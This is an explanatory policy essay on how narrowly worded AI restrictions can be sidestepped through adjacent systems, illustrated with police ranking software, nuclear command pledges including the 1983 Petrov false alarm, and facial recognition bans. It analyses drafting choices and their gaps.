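# Writing AI restrictions that cannot be sidestepped through neighbouring systems

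## What a narrow AI restriction is and how it loses its effect

A narrow AI restriction is a law, treaty, contract term or public pledge that forbids or limits the use of AI for one task, such as launching a nuclear weapon, identifying a face or firing on a person without human approval. That task rarely determines the outcome alone, because other software gathers and merges the data and suggests what to do. This software can shape the same outcome without anyone breaking the rule.

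In a hypothetical case, a city police agency bans AI from deciding whom to arrest. It later buys software that scores every suspect in an open case and ranks them from highest to lowest. Each morning a sergeant prints the list, and officers arrest the first ten people on it. No AI has formally decided on an arrest, but the scores alone determine that the tenth person is arrested and the eleventh is not.

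### The decision chain

The words "decide whom to arrest" are the rule's scope definition, the part of a restriction that settles which systems and uses it covers. This definition names a single function, which is one step in a decision chain that runs from observation to result: sense, fuse, assess, recommend, decide, act. In the police agency, cameras, plate readers and tip lines do the sensing. A program fuses their output with addresses and criminal records, assesses each suspect by computing a score, and recommends by printing a ranked list. The sergeant decides and the officers act.

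The rule covers only the decision. The software handles fusion, assessment and recommendation, so it is an adjacent system, meaning one that works at another step of the chain and feeds the same decision. It is also a decision-support system, since it ranks and recommends while a human formally decides.

Functional influence is the degree to which a system's output changes what people finally do, whatever the system is called. Here it is nearly total, because the officers always take the top ten. If the sergeant read the files and struck off half the names, the influence would be much lower even with the same software and the same rule, so it can't be determined from a product description.

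Whether the agency's rule has lost its effect also depends on what its drafters wanted. The rule still works if they wanted a named officer to answer for every arrest, because the sergeant signs, but it has failed if they wanted to keep statistical scores from determining who loses their liberty. A critic who calls the arrest list a circumvention assumes the second purpose, and that assumption is open to dispute if the drafters never wrote their purpose down.

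### In, on and out of the loop

If challenged about the list, the agency would point to the sergeant and say that there is a human in the loop. The standard definitions of that phrase come from weapons policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes them from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and fires without any human input. Similarly, systems in other fields may wait for approval, proceed unless somebody stops them, or proceed regardless.

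The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* matches the three phrases to categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons: semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. The match is imperfect because, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2013) pointed out, the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised systems. Drafters who borrow the term therefore have to say whose definition they are using.

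A bigger difficulty is that whether a human is in the loop depends on which process the loop covers. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. A human is in the loop if it covers the launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and off, but only on the loop if the process is keeping distance from the car ahead. In the police agency, the sergeant is in the loop for each arrest, but nobody is in the loop for the selection of ten names from several thousand.

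The phrase "human in the loop" also sets no minimum for what the human has to do. It covers both someone who studies each file and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli borrows a list of nine roles for the human from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The roles include correcting errors, taking the blame, slowing the process down and preserving a job. All nine fit the phrase, though they serve different purposes.

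Many military writers now equate the loop with fighter pilot John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle, which resembles a smaller version of the decision chain. On that reading, a person who only decides has left the observing and orienting to someone or something else.

DiNapoli concludes that the Defense Department should drop the "loop" vocabulary and ask how much control people keep over the whole human-machine system. That is a better question, but it is much harder to answer from the outside, which is one reason official texts still refer to the loop.

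### Four ways to keep the words and lose the effect

Some failures are simple. If the agency connected the ranking software to a warrant system and warrants went out with no officer involved, it would break its own rule as written, and the remedy would be enforcement.

Other omissions are deliberate. Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. Someone who thinks it should cover mines disagrees with the policy, and better drafting would not resolve that. The cases that matter here lie between these two. People comply with the wording, but the outcome the drafters wanted to prevent happens anyway, without anyone having chosen to allow it. This happens in four main ways.

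*A substitute technique produces the same result.* A ban on facial recognition, for instance, still allows people to be recognised by their clothes or gait. Substitution can also happen without bad faith. Markus Naarttijärvi, who traced Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013, describes a slow case in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Legislators treated communications metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) as much less sensitive than the content of calls. That was reasonable in the 1960s, when metadata meant a list of numbers dialled from a landline. But legislators reused the analysis almost word for word after metadata had come to include a mobile phone's minute-by-minute location, and metadata can now reveal things that content does not.

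One kind of data can also stand in for another. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes a study of a medical algorithm that scored patients' health risks without using race as a variable. The algorithm used past health costs as a proxy for need, and because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. A rule against using race as an input would not have prevented this.

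If the police agency replaced its software with a points spreadsheet that produced the same ten names, that would be substitution. Renaming the old software would be a plain violation. If the drafters had knowingly permitted points tables because a defence lawyer can check the sums, the spreadsheet would fall in a gap they intended.

*Influence moves to an earlier step.* In the arrest list example, the rule covers only the decision, but in practice the choice has already been made during assessment and recommendation. Nuclear pledges differ on this point. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that some cover the actions that inform a launch decision, while others cover only the decision. An intended gap would be different. If the drafters had written that analysts may use rankings to choose which files to read first, a ranking that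 ordered the reading would be within their plan, but a ranking that ordered the arrests would not.

*Another party does the restricted thing.* The agency might buy its morning list, or the arrests, from a neighbouring force without such a rule. This is a violation if the rule covers anyone acting on the agency's behalf. If the city council left the other force out because the council has no authority over it, the council knew about the gap and accepted it, at least for what that force does for itself.

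A Swedish restriction on surveillance had an intended gap from the start and was later loosened. In 2008 Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained the power to tap cables crossing the border, and after a public backlash the government barred the police and the security service from directing that collection. Both could still receive the agency's reports, which Parliament had openly allowed. In 2013 the security service and a national police department gained the power to direct collection, and in 2019 a limit on using intelligence in ongoing criminal investigations replaced a ban on receiving intelligence about them.

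*A permitted system gradually takes on new uses.* In Kornweitz's example, software that controls workers' access to company grounds comes to track attendance or detect whether people are wearing face masks. No one would call any single decision along the way a breach. Staff could have argued about the permission if the employer had announced all three purposes at the outset, and tracking attendance would have broken a promise if the employer had ruled it out.

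A restriction can also weaken because the legislature amends it. The Verfassungsblog essay calls one form of this a safeguard rollback, in which a power keeps its purpose but the conditions on its use loosen. Sweden's 2007 act on preventive surveillance required "particular reasons" to assume that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. Since 2015, a "significant risk" has been enough, and the threshold is lower still for members of an organisation that poses such a risk. Rollbacks need political attention because a legislature can amend any scope definition.

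### Function creep

The gradual route is called function creep, a term that writers on technology used for years without defining. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

Under this definition, the change has to be in the system's proper activity, meaning what it is supposed to do, so a malfunction does not count. The change also has to be transformative, so a faster version of the same ranking does not count either. Finally, it has to be imperceptible as a transformation. Everyone may see each step, but nobody recognises that the steps add up to a different kind of system. This last element separates function creep from ordinary innovation. A company that launches a new function and defends it in public has innovated, even if the innovation is a bad one. Koops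 argues that part of the wrong in function creep is that people never acknowledged the change as one that needed discussion.

Swedish surveillance law is a good example. A 1973 act allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners awaiting deportation, usually no more than three a year, and its drafters called it a significant departure from legal norms. When the government extended preventive surveillance far more widely in 2007, it cited the 1973 act to show that the new measures had a precedent.

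Creep also differs from a loophole that exists on the first day. The arrest list is a loophole because the agency bought the software to rank suspects, and a careful reader could have spotted the problem before the vote. It would be creep if the agency had bought the software to schedule follow-up interviews, detectives had then started to consult it before choosing whom to bring in, and a year later the morning arrests followed the printout. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the original rule, because the use did not yet exist. A drafter can close a loophole with better wording, but somebody has to review how the software is being used later to catch creep.

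Kornweitz objects that the word "creep" is misleading because it presents repurposing as an exception, when algorithmic systems are normally built for it. That is persuasive as a forecast, and a drafter should expect new uses, but Koops's test still applies because a common change can still be one that nobody discussed. A second objection to the definition is that some important changes involve no new function. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration (2026)* uses "drift" for a system that keeps its overall role but leans more and more towards one side of it. For example, a benefits system that both helps claimants and polices them might lean steadily towards policing. A clause against new purposes would not cover that change, because the stated purpose stays the same.

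### Why drafters write narrowly

Drafters usually have better reasons for narrow wording than carelessness or bad faith. *Defining the scope of AI regulations (2019)* draws requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must be precise, understandable and practical to apply. It must not be over-inclusive, that is, catch cases that the rule's objective gives no reason to regulate. A ban on any AI that influences an arrest would catch the program that transcribes an emergency call and the map that routes the patrol car. But the requirements also include flexibility and avoiding under-inclusion, and a rule that names one function tends to do worse on both than a broader one.

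Narrow restrictions are also easier to agree on. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development (2020)* lists clear lines among the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed, and judges broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many applications. Its examples of success include treaties on blinding lasers and exploding bullets. Broader terms can meet objections during negotiation. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements in 2024, arguing that the phrase has no clear definition in international law. Countries can agree on loose wording, but often because it leaves the difficult question open. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), does not mean that a human is in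 the loop. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term.

A narrow restriction can still fit badly, however. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy texts with developers' documentation for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They found definitions that were too broad and too narrow at once. They argue that regulators who reserve the label "agentic" for the top two levels of an autonomy scale create a safe harbour for agents one level down that already plan and act through tools. Their evidence is the wording of the texts, so it shows where developers could avoid the rules but not how many have done so.

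The third reason is that a narrow restriction is easier to check. An inspector can look at the warrant system to see whether a program issued a warrant, but to find out how far a ranking swayed a sergeant, she would need the lists, the arrests, the files and some idea of what the sergeant would have done without the ranking. Checking is harder still between states, because an inspector may need to see what a government or company most wants to keep secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* predicts that AI treaties will share several difficulties with nuclear ones, including protecting sensitive information and verifying nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. It also judged that states would probably be less willing to pay for costly verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a relatively low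 priority for them.

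## Mapping the decision before restricting it: AI in nuclear command

Before restricting AI in a decision, a drafter should map the whole decision chain and mark the steps that the proposed wording covers. Nuclear use is a good first case because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control, but their wording covers different steps.

### From sensor to launch

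Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the US military's term for the people, procedures and equipment that let a president learn of an attack, choose a response and get the order to the forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the number of components at more than 250. Together they must meet an "always/never" requirement that an order from the president always gets through and that no weapon ever launches or detonates without one.

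The chain is shortest when missiles are already flying towards the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets, then ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland track the missiles, providing a second reading from a different kind of instrument. Warning crews combine the two readings. Officers assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading, while Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, prepares response options. The president chooses one of these options or none. A command centre sends any strike order as a coded message to silos, submarines and bombers, where crews check that it is genuine and carry it out.

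An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could take about half as long. The Pentagon publishes no timetable for the steps between launch and impact. Except for the detection time, the times below are rough estimates that specialists often repeat, many of them from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

| Step | Rough time | AI in use, planned or expected in the US |
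|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detection within minutes of liftoff | Semi-automated detection and tracking, already in use |
| Early warning | About three minutes, together with assessment | Merging of sensor data to cut false alarms |
| Attack assessment | Counted under early warning | Telling real warheads from decoys |
| Preparation of options | Mostly done in advance | Decision support, faster re-ranking of targets |
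| Leader's decision | Six to twelve minutes, briefing included | None; officials reserve this step for humans |
| Transmission | Counted under execution | Finding a working route for messages under attack |
| Execution | About five minutes from the order for silos, fifteen for submarines | No public plan |

Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the automated tracking in the first row is old technology. Most of the other entries come from Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, who expect AI mainly in warning and decision support and think it highly likely that integration has begun. Some of their evidence is strong, such as the 2025 testimony to Congress by the head of Strategic Command, who said that AI was central to modernising NC3, for processing data, sharing it with allies and supporting decisions, and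 that humans would keep the final say on nuclear use. They also cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns research and risk testing, not the warning network.

Two months later, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) he also judged AI's spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". By September 2026, Daryl Kimball was describing the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Governments keep the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how far this has gone.

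The table also leaves out a slower part of the chain. Leaders enter a crisis with expectations formed over days or weeks from intelligence reports, satellite pictures and staff analysis. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's troop movements, and the summary might reach a briefing that doesn't mention the model. When a warning arrives a week later, the president might already half expect it. Shanahan worries that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of the situation, and he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A map that starts at the missile's liftoff would miss this earlier influence.

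### The pledges side by side

The Arms Control Association has collected the official statements. In the table below, "assumed" means the wording takes a human decision for granted without requiring one.

| Text | Key words | Warning, assessment, options | Leader's decision | Transmission, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, where "critical" | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" |
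| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Assumed | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility"; weapons "under human control" | No | Responsibility only | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
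| US report to the 2026 nuclear treaty review | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Russian report to the same review | human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Yes | No |

The 2022 text is a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement that limits who may hold nuclear weapons. As Shanahan notes, it never mentions AI. This helps a drafter because the promise applies to any software, so nobody has to argue about whether a given program counts as AI. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul repeated the phrase in its Blueprint for Action. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, thereby accepting wording that covers more of the chain than its own statement does.

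Section 1638 covers what happens after the president decides, which the Biden–Xi sentence does not. It also protects the validation of messages from command authorities. The section is a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise these safeguards, and it sets no penalty.

The promise in the US report of May 2026 resembles the 2022 one but omits the words "all actions critical to". The Trump administration promised instead to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new promise is broader because no official can exempt a warning system by calling it uncritical. It may also be weaker, because the 2022 wording requires human control of each critical action, while a single officer who reads a machine's summary aloud to the president could count as a human in the loop for informing.

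China's white paper describes human control as a way to prevent unauthorised actions, which is the "never" half of the always/never requirement. A warning system is not a weapon and authorises nothing, so it falls outside that aim. The Russian phrase, known in an unofficial machine translation, does not specify a step in the decision. It sets a threshold for influence by requiring human judgment to be "decisive", but a leader who accepts whatever the screen shows has still formally made the decisive choice. India's plural "decisions" may cover raising the alert level or moving warheads as well as use. The United Kingdom was the most open about the rest of the chain. Its 2022 defence AI strategy promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

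### What "informing" and "critical" add

The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning, assessment and the preparation of options. Without it, software used at those steps would be an adjacent system outside the pledge. On its own, though, the word is far too broad. Saltini and colleagues note that most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, and ordinary radars and intelligence tools also feed into them. A promise of human control over everything that informs a nuclear decision would therefore cover most of what the armed forces observe.

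The word "critical" is meant to narrow this, and it works well enough for an obvious case such as a program that merges satellite and radar data into one verdict. It works less well for a filter that discards reflections of sunlight before anyone sees them. The filter seems routine, but one wrong setting could hide an attack or cause a false alarm. The language model that summarised troop movements is even harder to classify. It has almost no influence on most days, and whether it was critical on the day of a crisis may become clear only afterwards, if ever.

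The 2022 text also leaves open how much "control and involvement" a human must have. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are holding no active talks on applying the principle. Each government therefore decides privately which of its systems are critical. To remove that discretion, a drafter could name the covered steps, or forbid outside systems from taking over a listed job, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did for air-defence missiles.

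### The 1983 false alarm as a test

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. The computer indicated that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then four more, and rated the alarm's reliability as high. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to pass warnings to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead.

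He later said he was far from certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Other officers and the leadership would have had to act on the alarm before any launch, so a different report would not necessarily have started a war.

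Suppose an AI had merged the satellite and radar data that night and sent the General Staff a single line reporting five missiles with high confidence. The Biden–Xi wording would have allowed this, because the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have decided whether to fire. Section 1638, applied to the Soviet Union, would have required a human to carry out the order. The arrangement would also have satisfied China's, India's and Pakistan's statements, although a critic could ask whether control is "meaningful" when the only information comes from one machine. The Russian phrase would have left the same question open.

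Only the two texts with the word "informing" would have applied to the fusion program itself. Merging warning data is critical on any sensible reading, so the 2022 promise would have required human control and involvement at that step. An officer who watched the screen and pressed a key to forward the alarm might have been enough. The same officer could have been the human in the loop that the 2026 US wording called for.

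None of the texts describes Petrov's role. He could see that the satellite and the radar disagreed, he had his own reasons to doubt the satellite, and he could report his doubt to people who would listen. A clause that preserved this role would have to be much more specific, for example: "No system may merge or filter warning data unless an officer can see each sensor's reading separately and has the authority and the time to report a false alarm." Compliance would also be easier to check than under a clause requiring "control", at least for a state checking its own forces, because an auditor can look for the separate displays and the written authority.

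The same night can be used to argue for AI. A good fusion program might have used the lack of radar detections and the angle of the sun to flag a probable false alarm sooner than Petrov did. The pledges would not have required such a program either.

### Arguments for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI at this step point out that the existing arrangement has failed before. Software that compares many sensors at once could reject more false alarms and confirm real attacks sooner. Shanahan, who is generally wary of AI in nuclear command, says its possible stabilising effects include better early warning and more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces. If assessment takes one minute instead of three, the president has two more minutes to think.

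No country has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train an AI system on tests and simulations, and an adversary may try to feed it false signals. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment. This automation bias would matter most in the rare case where the machine is wrong. Kimball adds that commanders may receive ready-made options that leave out less violent ways to resolve a crisis. Any minutes saved may not give the president more time to decide, because an adversary with similar tools may attack faster.

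Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI adds a reading or replaces one. A program that flags a likely reflection of sunlight, while the officer can still see the satellite and radar readings separately, gives the officer one more reason to doubt an alarm. A program that shows only a merged verdict hides the kind of conflict between readings that Petrov relied on. The 2022 pledge permits both designs, provided that a person is involved. Shanahan judges that, overall, the risks of greatly shortening decision times or reducing the human part in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, which would not rule out the first design.

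### The case for a narrow pledge

Even agreement on "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which can seem very modest next to this list of risks, was hard to obtain. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Xi accepted it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that two months before Xi's acceptance, China declined to sign the Seoul text with the "all actions" phrase. China thus turned down a multilateral text with the broad wording and accepted a bilateral one with the narrow wording, although the change of forum may have mattered as much as the change of words.

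Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, defended the sentence on those terms. *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (The Star, 2024) reports that he called human control of the decision "a good place to start" and said that neither country was about to hand its weapons to AI. A narrow promise also leaves governments free to install warning software that could prevent a false alarm, and it doesn't require them to reveal how their warning systems work. A narrow promise that both sides understand the same way might be worth more than a broad one that each side quietly interprets to fit its own plans.

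The drawback is that the pledge forbids something nobody was planning to do. Shanahan welcomes the 2024 agreement but thinks it draws attention away from the harder problem of false confidence in the information leaders receive. He considers automated launch authority a grave risk but a relatively easy one to prohibit. The narrow pledge is therefore reasonable as a first clause, but inadequate if no others follow.

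### A numerical limit instead

In 2024 Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued for a different kind of rule, modelled on the regulation of civilian nuclear power. Governments would agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch and assess every change to the command system against it, whether or not the change involved AI. US reactor regulators already take this approach, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage.

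A limit on the outcome appeals to a drafter trying to prevent circumvention because it covers every step of the chain, including the intelligence summary and the sunlight filter, without defining "AI", "critical" or "informing". It also permits AI that lowers the risk, which a ban on AI in early warning would not.

A simple calculation shows both the attraction and the difficulty. Take a launch ordered in response to a false warning. Its yearly probability is roughly

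*P = f × q*

where *f* is the number of false alarms per year that reach the leader and *q* is the probability that the leader launches in response to one of them. With one such alarm every ten years and a one-in-a-thousand chance of launch, *P* is one in 10,000 per year. If AI removes nine false alarms out of ten, *P* falls to one in 100,000. But a leader who knows that the system is rarely wrong may believe the remaining alarms more readily. If *q* rises to one in a hundred, *P* is back at one in 10,000 and the better software has gained nothing. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *q* for a president at three in the morning. Estimating how much a human check adds takes experiments with people as well as tests of software.

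The historical record can't supply the missing number. The United States has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without an accidental launch. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly probability as high as 3.7 per cent, so it can't show that the risk is below one in a million. Reactor regulators have more evidence, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation that include several accidents.

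A government would therefore have to rely on models of its own secret systems, and other governments would have to take the result on trust. The limit also would not guarantee that a human decides. A fully automatic system could meet it on paper, which would be unacceptable to anyone who wants a person to be accountable for the use of nuclear weapons. The proposal is a weak replacement for human control. It is more useful inside a government, as a test that any new warning software must pass in addition to the pledge.

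Kimball favours a political commitment, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. This proposal does not mention AI, but it would change the whole decision process, because a leader who doesn't have to respond within minutes has time to find out where a warning came from.

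### Where the pledges stood in December 2026

In 2026, diplomats moved away from specific wording on nuclear command. The first draft of the outcome document for the NPT review conference, which ended in May, referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The fourth revision did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). InDepthNews (2026), a small outlet and the only source for this detail, reported that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes all five recognised nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments on the number and role of their weapons. The conference then failed to adopt anything, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran.

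In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists nothing on AI in nuclear command. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If a future agreement restricts "super intelligence", a government could argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary program for sorting satellite signals.

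In November, after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This extends to conventional operations, which the 2024 sentence did not cover. But it refers only to human involvement, whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human control, and "major" is another undefined threshold. Bessent did not mention warning systems or nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

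New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has 75 parties, ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration warning that AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise nuclear risks. The declaration also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Unlike any of the nuclear powers' own pledges, it names early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states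 boycotted the conference.

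## Choosing what the rule names: the case of facial recognition

The nuclear pledges differ in which steps of the decision chain they cover. After choosing the steps, a drafter has to decide whether the rule names a technique, a type of data, a purpose or a result to identify the systems it covers. Facial recognition is a useful case because lawmakers have tried all four, and police forces have had years to respond.

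Facial recognition software converts measurements of a face in an image into a string of numbers and searches a database of known faces for similar strings. US police mostly use it after a crime to identify someone in a picture. Live facial recognition runs the same comparison on everyone who passes a camera. San Francisco passed the first US city ban in 2019, and more than a dozen cities had followed by early 2021, according to the digital rights group EFF. Some, including New Orleans, later changed their minds (Fortune, *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias*, 2025).

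| What the rule names | Typical words | What it misses | What it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | "facial recognition" | A search by clothes or gait | A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it |
| Type of data | "biometric" | Clothes, bags, cars | A drone that finds lost walkers by body heat |
| Purpose | "for law enforcement" | The same scan by a shop or a charity | A police search for a missing child |
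| Result | "identifying or following a person" | Software that only suggests whom to watch | A hospital system that locates wandering patients |

### The technique: "based on an individual's face"

The code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019) defines face recognition technology as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, or any information obtained from it, on city-issued software or devices.

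A rule that names a technique is easy to check, because a purchasing officer can ask the vendor whether a product compares faces. Naming the technique also addressed false matches, which concerned many supporters of the bans. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) cites US government tests that found more false matches for Asian and African American faces. Police jailed Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, for nearly a week over a false match to a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never entered.

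Even this narrow wording was too broad. Many ordinary phones verify their owners by face, so a department that bought them would have acquired a banned technology. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for an amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). Departments may now buy such products if the maker built the feature in, no version without it is available and the department needs the product for other functions. They still may not use the face feature.

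### A search without faces

Veritone, a US video analytics company, sells a product called Track that finds people in video by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. In a demonstration that BGR describes, an investigator selected a backpack, the colour grey and long sleeves, and the software returned a list of possible matches to review. Track can also arrange sightings of one person across several cameras and places into a timeline. Police can add footage from body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos and residents' phones or doorbells.

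MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. When the article was published, Track worked only on recorded video, but the chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a live version within a year.

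Steelberg said the idea for it came from asking how to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He also said that cameras often don't capture a usable face, a reason unrelated to bans.

A system must meet all three parts of San Francisco's definition. Track is clearly an automated or semi-automated process. It arguably "assists in identifying" someone too, because although it supplies no name, it leads detectives to other footage that may show a face or a number plate. But it does not work from the face, so it does not meet the third part. The clause on information does not apply either, since it covers only information that comes from face recognition.

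San Francisco still regulates Track through a much wider category in the same chapter of its code, "surveillance technology", which covers software that processes visual information about identifiable people. Departments need the legislature's approval to use anything in this category. Banning one technique outright and requiring permission for similar ones is a sensible design, but a 2024 ballot measure weakened it for the police, who can now use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval.

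Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, defended Track as a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the relevant parts of a video faster, and denied that it is a general surveillance tool. But Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said it was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people at scale. His colleague Nathan Wessler argued that it does more than save time, because police could now search footage that shows no faces, which they would previously have ignored. He pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same to the software every day.

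Gacek and the ACLU could both be right, because police can use the same search to cut forty hours of footage to ten minutes after a robbery or to follow a protester home. As with the arrest list, whether Track circumvents a ban depends on what the council feared. If it feared a false match to a stranger's booking photo, Track mostly avoids that, though an officer may still stop the wrong man in a grey shirt. If it feared that the police could reconstruct anyone's movements, Track is a substitute technique in the full sense. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any department had adopted Track in a place that bans facial recognition, so there is evidence that Track offers a way round the bans and that the company intended this, but no confirmed case of a police force using it that way.

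### The data: "biometric"

One possible fix is to name the kind of data instead of the tool. Many state and city laws refer to biometric data, usually meaning traits that stay with a person, such as the face, fingerprints or gait. Wessler considers the term far from clearly defined, and Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* treats body size as a borderline case because a person's build can change.

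The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) went further than most. It kept a face clause like San Francisco's and extended the ban to software that logs characteristics of a person's "face, head, or body" to infer, among other things, where that person is. It also banned recognition from "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics ascertained from a distance". Both additions apply to recordings as well as live video. The council was trying to ban techniques before its own police had them, and the preamble mentions a US military laser meant to identify people by their heartbeat from 200 metres away and Chinese police tests of gait recognition.

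Track, as MIT Technology Review described it, probably falls within this wording. Build and hair are characteristics of the body and head, and a timeline of sightings shows where someone has been. Oakland is therefore a poor example of a city where Track gives the police a legal alternative to facial recognition. But a version that searched only for a grey shirt and a backpack would fall outside the wording, because a shirt is not a characteristic of the body, and it could still track Wessler's winter pedestrian.

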